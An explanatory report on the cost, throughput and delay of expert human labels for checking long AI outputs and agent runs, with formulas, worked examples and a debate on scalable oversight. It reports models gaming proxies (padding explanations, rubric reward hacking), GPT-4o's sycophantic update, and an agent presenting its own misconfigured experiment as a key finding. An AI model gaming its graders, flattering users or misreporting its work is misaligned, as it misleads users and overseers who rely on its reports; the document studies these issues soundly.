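# The cost and speed of expert human evaluation for long AI outputs and agent runs

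## What an expert label is and what makes up its cost

An expert label is a qualified human's judgement of an AI system's output, such as a doctor's verdict on a medical answer or a senior engineer's verdict on a code change. AI developers treat these judgements as the best available measure of quality, and researchers often call them gold labels. Because expert labels are slow and costly to obtain, developers train their models mostly on automatic scores and occasionally use experts to check whether those scores still track quality. An expert can judge a short answer in minutes but may need hours for a long report, a change across many code files or the record of an agent that worked for hours. The time and expense then begin to limit how often anyone can run the check.

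### Training against a proxy

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, an automatic score rates each one, and the training algorithm makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is a proxy for the quality the developers want. It may come from a reward model (a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer), a suite of software tests, or a machine grader (another language model that marks the response, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric). Experts could not do this scoring themselves because training produces too many responses. In experiments on medical and science questions in *Rubric Dropout*, for example, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and trained for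 600 steps.

Training favours whatever scores well, including outputs that the proxy scores wrongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy score, but the score no longer matches what users want. A developer who only re-runs the proxy on new prompts may therefore miss the problem.

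Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they optimised against a small model, the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. In one set of experiments the system drew many responses and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, and there the true score followed the curve

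R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised system has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast exploitation of the proxy eats into it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the whole gain. Reinforcement learning gave a similar hump, with log d in place of d inside the bracket.

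That fall requires errors in the proxy that the model can learn to exploit. If the proxy were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, only part of each apparent gain would be real (half, if quality and noise varied equally), but quality would never go down. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows one exploitable error in a small setting where a program can compute true quality exactly. The model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The proxy rewarded explanations that cited enough features of the request to settle the decision, and it did not penalize citing irrelevant ones. The model learned to add irrelevant features, and one late explanation cited eight features where three mattered. The proxy score ended at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

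Some imperfect proxies do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks outputs correctly, so the highest-scoring output is the best one. Nobody can tell from the proxy score alone whether a proxy is harmless.

### Spot checks and the proxy–gold gap

The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the proxy's ratings of outputs and experts' ratings of the same outputs. Developers can estimate it with a spot check, in which experts label a small sample of outputs pulled during training. The number of labels needed depends on how small a gap the developers want to detect.

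Yang and colleagues ran a version of this with a stronger model in the expert's place. A cheap machine grader scored every response in training, and a stronger one, at 20 times the price, graded a separate set of questions every 20 steps. On medical questions the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the cheap grader's score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. A team watching only the cheap grader's score would have trained for 360 more steps and ended with a worse model. The stronger grader can also make mistakes, so Yang and colleagues base their conclusion on the divergence of the curves rather than the size of the gap, since a fixed bias in either grader would shift its curve up or down without changing its shape.

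Using a stronger machine grader helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one medical model against a weak machine grader and another against a strong one. On an outside benchmark, the first model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the second was still improving when training ended. But even with the strong grader, a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected 15–21% of the rubric points the medical model newly earned at each checkpoint. Judges working without the rubric also preferred the model as it was before this training, so the rubric had left out part of what makes an answer good.

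Human checks only help if someone acts on them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The testers were having informal conversations with a finished model, which is looser than labelling a sample during training, but they had noticed something the metrics missed.

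### What experts do when they label

An expert may judge one output, compare two, or do the task alone, and these jobs take very different amounts of time. Judging one output means reading it and giving it a score or a pass/fail grade. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, uses such labels, including scores from 1 to 6 that two or three experts each gave to school essays.

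*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, is a good example of labelling by comparison. Experienced professionals ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by a human in the same occupation. People often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to score either one, but a comparison doesn't show whether the better report is good enough, and the expert has to read both.

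A human baseline is a timed attempt by a skilled person at the job the AI was given. It is usually the most expensive kind of expert work, but developers can reuse it. In GDPval, one human deliverable served as the comparison for several models. Reported times may include more than the attempt itself. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, the vendor's staff spent 4 hours per task, or 3,400 hours over 850 recorded runs. The screen recordings total only 166 hours, about 12 minutes a run, so most of the time probably went into designing and documenting the tasks.

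For agents (models that act through tools over many steps), the expert can label either the result of a run or the individual steps in its trajectory, the full record of actions, tool calls and observations. Result labels are simpler. For *OSReward* (2026), three people independently judged each computer-use run and a further review settled disagreements, which took roughly 800 hours in total. Step labels are more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix, but people agree on them much less. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step at which a failed run went wrong. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed 66.1% of the time on which role in the system was responsible.

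Those were students, but professionals disagree too. The graders in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time, and Dev and colleagues warn against treating any human label as error-free. This is the main reason to pay more than one person to read the same output.

### The cost formula

The bill for a batch of labels is

Cost = N × k × h × r + F + V

where N is the number of labels, k the number of readers per label, h the hours each reader spends, r the hourly rate, F the fixed cost of recruiting, training and calibrating the readers, and V the vendor's margin. Review time is k × h, the total person-hours behind one label, plus any time spent on quality control.

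In the RAND study, administrative assistants with no special training in writing each marked 47 essays in about five hours, with one reader per essay. At $60 an hour, that is $300, or $6.38 an essay. A machine grader marked the same batch for $0.19 and was slightly more accurate. The accuracy of both could be measured only because earlier expert labels existed.

The number of readers is the part of a label's cost that is easiest to overlook. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost of several collections of labelled agent runs at an assumed $20 an hour. For one of them, TRAIL, a first reader spent 35 minutes on each run and four more spent 20 minutes each verifying the labels, for a total of 115 minutes, or about $38 a run. For another, Who&When, three experts spent 84.3 person-hours on 184 runs, which comes to 27.5 minutes and $9.20 a run. *MAADBench* reports the 27.5 minutes as the time per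 annotator, which would bring the cost for three annotators to about $27.50 a run, but the 84.3 person-hours already include all three experts' time.

A cheaper design uses several annotators only for calibration. For *Counsel* (2026), a set of labels on agent runs, three annotators labelled the same 15 runs to measure how well they agreed. After that, each run had one annotator, who took 20 to 30 minutes, and a senior annotator periodically reviewed the work.

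Fixed costs depend on how selective the buyer is. GDPval's professionals needed at least four years in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The fixed cost per label falls as each expert judges more cases. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators had a two-hour training session with five practice items, followed by a calibration round, and then took 68 minutes per case. The training session adds three minutes per case for an annotator who judges 40 cases and 24 minutes for one who judges five.

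The vendor's margin is usually a percentage of the other costs. Dev and colleagues cite the crowd-work platform Prolific, which charges academics 33.3% on top of a recommended $12 an hour, so the buyer pays about $16 an hour. Firms that supply doctors or lawyers set their own terms, and hourly rates vary widely by profession.

### Throughput and delay

Throughput is the number of finished labels a pool of experts delivers per week:

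Throughput = expert hours available per week ÷ (k × h)

Doubling the number of experts halves the time needed to finish a batch. The reading cost stays the same, but the buyer has to recruit and train twice as many people. If a document takes four hours to read carefully, its evaluation will take at least four hours, however many experts are available.

Delay matters because training can continue while experts are labeling. If one training step took ten minutes, the 360 steps that Yang and colleagues ran after the true score had peaked would take two and a half days. Expert labels on the step-240 model that took three days to come back would arrive after the run had finished. The team could pause training until the labels came in and pay for idle hardware. Or it could continue and, if the labels showed a problem, go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, which would waste the computing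 in between. The formula for label cost includes neither the idle hardware nor the wasted computing.

### The review ratio

The review ratio is review time divided by the time a skilled human would need to produce the same output. In GDPval, one grader took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work that took professionals 404 minutes to produce, a ratio of 0.27. Three graders assessed each sample, which brings the total review time to 327 minutes and the ratio to 0.81. Software timed each grader's first look at a task, so the review time includes learning what the task is. The professionals estimated their own production times, and other experts checked those estimates.

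When reviewing a result takes much less time than doing the task, checking the AI's work is worthwhile even if the AI often fails. Patwardhan and colleagues model a worker who lets the AI try once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it is not good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − p)H, where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, H is the time the human needs to do the task, and p is the chance that the AI's work is good enough. This is less than H only if p is greater than (M + R)/H. Models run in minutes, so M is small compared with H, and with a single reader the threshold is close to the review ratio, R/H, of 0.27. GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, slowed the worker down, while using o4-mini, which succeeded 29.1% of the time, took about as long as working without AI.

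### A worked example

This example compares a two-page answer that an expert reads in 10 minutes with a 60-page report that takes 4 hours. Two experts read each one, at an assumed round rate of $100 an hour. Ten experts work 40 hours a week, so 400 hours are available each week. The example also assumes that the buyer wants 100 labels, each expert first does two hours of paid training, recruiting is free, and the vendor adds a third to the cost. A skilled person would need one hour to write the answer and 40 hours to write the report.

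| | Two-page answer | 60-page report |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per label | 2 × 10 min = 20 min | 2 × 4 h = 8 h |
| Reading cost per label | $33 | $800 |
| Labels per week from ten experts | 400 ÷ ⅓ = 1,200 | 400 ÷ 8 = 50 |
| Reading cost, 100 labels | $3,333 | $80,000 |
| Training, 10 × 2 h × $100 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Vendor's margin, one third | $1,778 | $27,333 |
| Full cost per label | $71 | $1,093 |
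| Reading time for the batch | 3.3 hours | 2 weeks |
| Review ratio | 20 min ÷ 1 h = 0.33 | 8 h ÷ 40 h = 0.20 |

The report costs 24 times as much to read as the answer, but only about 15 times as much once training and margin are included, because the same $2,000 of training makes up a much larger share of the answer's cost. The report also has the lower review ratio, so checking it costs less relative to the work it replaces, but each label still costs over $1,000.

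The difference in delay is harder to remove by spending more. If each training step takes ten minutes, the experts finish reading the 100 short answers within about 20 steps, the interval at which Yang and colleagues ran their machine check. The 100 reports take two weeks to read, but a 600-step run would finish in a little over four days. The buyer could have the experts read only 20 reports and get the results in two working days, but the estimate of the gap would be much rougher.

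## Three views on whether expert checking can keep up

Researchers disagree about whether expert checking can keep up as AI systems produce longer and harder work. Some expect small samples of expert labels to remain sufficient and affordable. Others expect human checking to limit how much AI work people can safely use. A third group would have experts write the marking criteria and test the markers, with machines doing most of the marking. The texts behind these views span ten years, and some are about cleaning robots or whole economies, so their arguments may not carry over directly to expert labels.

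### The case for a few good labels

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, suggests combining a limited number of true evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect proxy. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the developer would train it to please a user who "spent a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible.

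They call one version of this semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent's performance counts on every attempt, but the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of them, chosen at random or by the agent. A simple agent would ignore the unlabelled attempts and learn very slowly. A better agent would use the few labels to learn which easily measured signals to trust. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that a check for visible dirt is an even simpler approximation that still works. It could then learn to clean from very few detailed evaluations.

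Sparse labels might even discourage cheating. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's happy reaction stops predicting the real reward, and a robot that relies on such predictions has a reason to keep them accurate. The argument requires a reliable detailed evaluation, so someone has to look under the rug. It was also part of a research proposal, and the first experiment that Amodei and colleagues suggested was a simple control task with the reward visible on a random 10% of attempts.

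*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a small amount of human feedback could train an agent. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and picked the clip they preferred. A reward model learned to predict their choices, the agent trained on those predictions, and the contractors compared new clips. The agents learned most of the tasks from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

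Two details of that experiment matter for planning spot checks. Collecting feedback during training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, so the timing of labels mattered as well as their number. Selecting clips on which several reward models disagreed, in an attempt to find the most informative ones, made results worse on some tasks.

The labels in that experiment were very cheap because the contractors were not experts and an average comparison of two clips, each one or two seconds long, took three to five seconds. For the simulated robots, 700 comparisons at four seconds each come to about 47 minutes. If each comparison involved two of the 60-page reports from the earlier worked example, at four hours a report, 700 comparisons would take 5,600 hours and cost $560,000 at $100 an hour. That cost is a strong reason not to train a reward model directly on expert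 readings of long reports. It is a weaker argument against spot checks, because estimating a gap usually takes far fewer labels than teaching a model what people want.

A statistical argument also supports small samples. The precision of an average estimated from a random sample depends on the sample's size and how much the outputs vary, and hardly at all on the total number of outputs. A hundred labels drawn from ten thousand outputs give about the same precision as a hundred drawn from ten million. A developer whose model produces a thousand times as many outputs therefore doesn't need a thousand times as many experts to estimate the average proxy–gold gap.

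This argument has limits. If one output in a thousand contains a disastrous flaw, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no such output. Training also changes the model, so last week's labels apply to an earlier version, and each new estimate needs a fresh sample. The argument also covers only the number of labels, and each label may become more expensive as outputs get longer.

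People who favour sparse checking assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they couldn't do themselves, since they only have to recognise success.

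Leike and colleagues also named a case where the assumption fails. If the output is a bare yes or no, the evaluator may have no quicker way to check it than to work out the answer. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. A long report contains much of its own explanation, which should help its reader. They warned that their research direction was not guaranteed to succeed.

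### Is checking easier than doing?

Many everyday cases support the assumption that checking work takes less time than doing it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two examples. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check the solution quickly. A team of engineers might need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while checking that the site works takes very little time.

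Computer scientists have a formal version of the intuition that checking is easier than solving. The class NP consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But NP leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check, and for some of those, checking is harder than solving. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

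A defender of delegation can reasonably answer the stopping-program example by pointing out that a buyer doesn't have to accept every program. If the buyer can't tell whether a program stops, they can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. Similarly, an editor can refuse to assess a claim in a report until the writer supplies the data and the calculation. This moves some of the work of checking onto the producer, and AI producers work cheaply.

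The answer is weaker when the producer gains from fooling the checker, because an output may then look obviously right and still be wrong. This can happen even if a model has no intention to deceive. A model trained on human approval could learn to make the mistakes that a hurried expert fails to notice, just as the access-control model learned to pad its explanations.

To certify that a program has no exploitable flaw, a security reviewer has to consider every input an attacker might try, which may be harder than writing a secure program in the first place. But once somebody points to a particular flaw, the reviewer can usually confirm it quickly by running the attack. An expert who has help finding flaws may therefore need much less time than one who searches alone, but confirming those flaws doesn't prove that no others remain.

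Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 experiment, has argued for years that people can safely hand much of the work to AI if they check the results. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, a sceptical alignment researcher, writes that his best guess is that Christiano thinks verification is "easy" in some general sense. Wentworth thinks that if he shared that one belief, his views would mostly match Christiano's, because delegation would then be fundamentally workable. He doesn't share it, and gives as an example the ordinary goods in his own house, which he thinks have flaws that buyers fail to notice.

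The reply is that delegation doesn't require catching every flaw. Checking can be hard and still be easier than doing the work. For example, buying a refrigerator makes sense as long as noticing what is wrong with the one in the shop is easier than building a better one, even if the buyer misses some flaws.

If GDPval's single-grader ratio of 0.27 held for a job that takes a person 160 hours, one grader would need about 43 hours to judge the result. At $100 an hour, each label would cost over $4,000. Leike and colleagues could therefore be right that checking is much easier than doing the work, and expert labels could still cost enough to create the bottleneck that others worry about.

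### The case that human checking becomes the bottleneck

The fullest economic version of this worry comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

c = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, S is their stock of experience, and t is the time until the outcome is known, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can predict the outcome without waiting for it.

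More experienced experts are also paid more. If pay rises faster than experience, their checks cost more even though they take less time. For example, if pay is proportional to experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience who needs a quarter of the time earns eight times as much per hour, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect this to affect the hardest and longest work first.

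In the formula, t is how long an error could stay hidden while the expert is responsible for the outcome, not how long the review takes. The cost it calculates is therefore closer to the cost of insurance than of reading. That fits a firm that wants an engineer to sign off on a bridge. In a spot check during training, the expert gives an opinion on a sample and guarantees nothing, so most of the cost is reading time. The formula is therefore poor evidence about how long a label takes, though it does explain why nobody can fully check a ten-year strategy in a week at any price.

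Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the difference between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to check. They expect firms to use AI for tasks in that gap anyway, because a firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the damage. They expect firms to keep paying experts where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and to skip expert checking elsewhere.

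Their model also has an equation for how well AI systems stay aligned with what people want. Alignment settles at T / (T + ηG), where T is the human time spent on steering and checking, G is the measurability gap, and η sets how quickly unchecked systems drift. If the gap doubles, human time must also double to keep alignment steady, so a fixed amount of checking can't keep up as the gap grows. This conclusion depends on Catalini and colleagues' assumption that drift grows in proportion to the gap. A developer could test that assumption by tracking whether the proxy–gold gap widens faster in more capable models.

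Like Amodei and colleagues, they expect people to rely on sampling, which they call "inevitable" once AI output outgrows the supply of experts. But sampling in 2016 was a way to train a robot, while in 2026 it is a fallback for when people can't check everything. This difference in purpose explains much of the disagreement. A developer can learn from a hundred labels that a proxy has gone wrong, but a hospital can't use them to determine whether a particular treatment plan is one of the bad ones.

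Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of experts to shrink. People become experts by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over that work. Meanwhile, experts who check AI output produce data that trains AI to replace them. Both effects seem plausible, and they would mean higher hourly rates and longer waits for buyers of labels. They would take years to show up fully, so current pay can't show whether the prediction is right.

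Under the theory, checking can still be cheap in large areas. Catalini and colleagues give protein folding and mathematical proofs as examples, because people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine found it. Most long reports and open-ended agent runs lack such a test.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faces a related problem. It rates models on tasks that skilled people have also completed while being timed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". As models master longer tasks, METR needs people to attempt longer tasks too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum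 rate of $50 an hour. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on several weeks of such work alongside their jobs.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the price of a whole test suite much higher. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The same hours would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, so the larger figure implies pay of over $300 an hour or a lot of overhead. The rising price of these reusable human baselines shows that measuring what AI can do is getting expensive, but not that judging a sample of outputs is getting expensive at the same rate.

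Lee also argues that goals often change during long projects, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. Managers already struggle to judge employees on such projects. If experts disagree more about a month of work than about an hour, a buyer needs more readers for each label as well as more hours from each reader.

Very little research tests these views at scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of an automated laboratory. So far, both the view that expert checking will become a bottleneck and the view that it won't rest more on argument than on trials.

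### The case for experts who set the standard and machines that apply it

Even if experts are scarce, developers can try to evaluate more work with each hour of expert time. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a way to do this called recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent on a task they can evaluate themselves. That agent then helps them evaluate the next agent, which works on a harder task, and so on. For a 60-page report, one trained agent might check the citations and another the arithmetic, leaving the expert to judge the argument.

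Leike later gave a simpler example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a model writes an entire code base, people will find it very hard to evaluate, because it may contain many subtle bugs and people are poor at finding bugs. If a second model points out possible bugs, a person can decide much more easily whether each one is real. This is the same asymmetry as in software security, and it has the same weakness, because the person's review is only as thorough as the second model's.

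Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, proposed testing how much a model can help ordinary people with tasks on which specialists succeed but ordinary people and current models both fail. Experimenters treat the specialists' answers as correct and measure how close ordinary people get with the model's help. In a first trial, on exam questions and timed reading comprehension, people who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided.

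The result was encouraging for the questions in the 2022 trial, which all had known answers. Nobody had trained the assistant to get wrong answers past its users. The trial didn't address the harder question of whether this kind of help works on a report with no answer key, written by a system that may be better at the subject than the reader.

The plainest proposal for marking comes from the RAND study of machine graders, where Dev and colleagues call the cost of human grading a primary bottleneck in evaluating models. They found that giving the machine a single rubric worked better than more elaborate methods, and they recommend machine graders to "replace or augment nonexpert human graders". They still call experts "the gold standard", so their study supports using machines where a developer would otherwise have hired crowd workers, but not in place of experts.

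The savings come from spreading a fixed amount of expert time over many outputs. Suppose an expert spends 20 hours writing a rubric for the 60-page reports, and experts then spend four hours reading each of 50 reports to test the machine's marks, for a total of 220 hours. The machine can then mark 1,000 reports that would have taken experts 4,000 hours. But experts spent 200 of those 220 hours carefully reading long reports. Calibrating a machine grader is itself a spot check, so this approach still depends on experts being able to judge a modest sample at an affordable cost.

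Catalini and colleagues raise a more serious objection. When one AI system checks another, the measured share of verified work can look good while real quality falls, because both systems may miss the same errors. The medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues partly support this. Other models caught many of the strong grader's mistakes, so different models don't share every error, but a better grader couldn't have made up for the gaps in the rubric.

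METR's November tests suggest where experts are still needed. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. These are only two tasks, but they are close to the jobs a developer would most like to hand over, which are judging open-ended work and deciding what to test.

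Practice also lags behind research. *Comprehension Audits* acknowledges that formal methods for supervising stronger systems have made progress in limited settings, but it found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using them in production. Machine graders with rubrics, the simplest form of the idea, are much more common.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about how review time grows with the length of the work. If an expert reads a 60-page report at the same speed as a two-page answer, review time grows in proportion to length. It grows more slowly if experts learn to skim the safe parts, and faster if they have to check every section for consistency with every other, since ten sections make 45 pairs to compare and twenty make 190. The case for sparse checking depends on review time growing no faster than length.

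How long checking takes also depends on whether the expert has to redo the task. An expert can often judge a legal memo by reading it, but may have to rerun a data analysis to know whether its conclusion is right. When that happens, the review ratio approaches one, Leike and colleagues' assumption fails, and a label costs about as much as the work itself.

A shortage of qualified people could also limit expert checking. A fixed sample of labels needs only a small pool of experts, but even a small pool may be hard to find if only a few dozen people in the world can judge the work, or if every laboratory wants the same people in the same week. Catalini and colleagues suggest that the pool may shrink.

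Whether expert checking is expensive also depends on the project's budget. Checking the 100 reports in the worked example costs about $109,000, which is roughly 1% of a $10 million training run but more than the entire budget of many academic projects. Repeating the check every 20 steps of a 600-step run would take 30 checks and cost about $3.3 million, so even the large developer would have to choose how often to check.

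The hardest question is whether machine help stays accurate on the newest models. An automated grader that matches expert judgments on last year's outputs may miss the subtler mistakes in this year's, and a developer can only find out by paying experts to label the new outputs.

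## How long experts take to judge long documents

A few studies have recorded how long experts take to judge a document, and the times range from about 15 minutes to about 13 hours. Most of that variation comes from the task, since some readers only said which report they preferred while others traced individual claims back to the scientific literature.

### Comparing finished work

The best time logs come from GDPval, whose graders took 109 minutes on average to judge work that took professionals 404 minutes to produce. Graders from the task's own occupation read the original request and any reference files (two-thirds of the tasks had at least one), ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and wrote a detailed justification. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok's work sometimes included the name Grok.

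The 109 minutes include time spent on the rival piece of work, so they overstate how long one document takes to judge. The review ratio of 0.27 may also be too high because the production time used to calculate it may be too low. Patwardhan and colleagues use 404 minutes in their speed analysis, but their summary of the same 220 tasks gives a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes), which would lower the ratio to 0.19. The tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, with a median of five hours, and we can't tell from a single average whether the long ones take proportionally more time to judge.

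OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 gradings per model. At 109 minutes and $86 in wages per grading, that would be about 3,600 hours and $170,000 per model. The real figures were probably well below this, because the 109 minutes cover only a grader's first look at a task, and graders who returned to the task with another model's work already knew the files.

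The graders' 71% agreement with one another is modest for so much reading. Two graders get full credit for making the same choice and half credit when only one of them calls a tie, so graders who flipped coins and never called ties would score 50%. OpenAI's machine grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with the humans 65.7% of the time, excluding 12 tasks it couldn't grade reliably. It did worse on the more capable OpenAI models. The humans also agreed with one another less about stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's, so a spot check on a strong model probably needs more readers per document than one on a weak model.

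A ranking also doesn't show how bad the losing work is. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review pieces on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated roughly 29% of them bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, and this time preferred the model's work in about 23% of cases. A developer who needs to know how serious the errors are has to pay for this extra review.

### Grading against an employer's standard

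Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has graded models against the standard it applies to its own staff. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports, research design and graphics (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each had one attempt at each task, with about the context a new employee would get. The leading models met 65% of the rubric items (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If an employee had submitted the models' work on any of these tasks, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

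One error from that round shows why such grading is slow. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on the text a model may produce) too low for the models it was evaluating, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The conclusions alone gave little reason for doubt, so a grader had to check how the experiment was set up to catch the flaw.

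Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for work from an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark scores.

Hong and colleagues write that these tasks take more work to evaluate than most standard benchmarks, but they don't say how many hours. At GDPval's pace, one grader would need about 120 hours to judge the 66 outputs from six models on 11 tasks. The only time Epoch AI gives comes from an earlier trial, *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which a researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, but that was time spent getting AI agents to attempt the work, not reviewing it.

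### Reading research reports

"Deep research" agents search the web or a library of papers and write long reports with citations. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, to judge such reports on computer-science questions. An expert read three reports on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes, or about 16 minutes a report. At 250 words a minute, an expert could read 4,000 words in that time, with no time left to open a source.

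In a more detailed version of the evaluation, the experts also flagged irrelevant passages, scored how fully each report answered the question, and checked five to eight of its central claims against the evidence it cited.

The experts agreed on only 55% of their preferences. Hwang and colleagues list other studies in which agreement on similar comparisons ranged from 68% to 84%. They conclude that preference rankings are best suited to deciding which system is better overall, and that measuring a particular quality, such as citation accuracy, requires labels for that quality. A developer could use the quick rankings to check whether the proxy ranks two versions of a model correctly, but the rankings would be little help in finding what the proxy gets wrong.

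A buyer can save time by giving the same reader several reports on one question. For each of the 12 questions in *DRBench Pro* (2026), three annotators with PhD-level training each scored the same six reports. That makes 216 readings, but annotators had to learn a new question only 36 times. Adding a senior reader takes more time. Annotators for *ReportLogic* (2026) earned about $28 for comparing two reports on several aspects of their logic. An expert then reviewed both reports and the annotators' reasons before settling the final label, and the $28 doesn't cover the expert's time.

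### Checking whether the claims are true

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave doctoral students the harder job of checking whether a report's statements are true. The students had published in the relevant field. Each wrote six research questions within their specialty, looked at AI-written reports answering them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They then labelled about 40 sentences per report as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

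A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. Most were real sentences that the researchers had changed to include an error, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect. The others were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source.

The specialists, working unaided, labelled 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly, although they had reported high confidence. Of the 143 hidden tests in the final test set, 120 contained planted errors, so a reader who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. The specialists got 56 wrong, which means they accepted between 33 and 56 planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound sentences they wrongly rejected.

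In three further rounds, the specialists could change their labels after seeing the verdict and reasoning of an AI checking agent, which was stronger each round. Nobody told them how good the agents were. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

In the first audit, the agent was right on 104 of the 143 tests. The specialists had got 56 tests wrong. The agent was right on 40 of these, and the specialists corrected 32 of those 40. The agent was also wrong on the other 16, and the specialists corrected none of them. The agent was wrong on 23 tests that the specialists had got right, but it misled them on only four. The specialists were good at judging the agent's arguments, but they didn't find errors that the agent had also missed. Catalini and colleagues describe the same danger when one AI system checks another.

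Some of the 30-point rise may have come from looking at the same sentences again rather than from the agent's help. Huang and colleagues describe no group that rechecked its labels without an agent.

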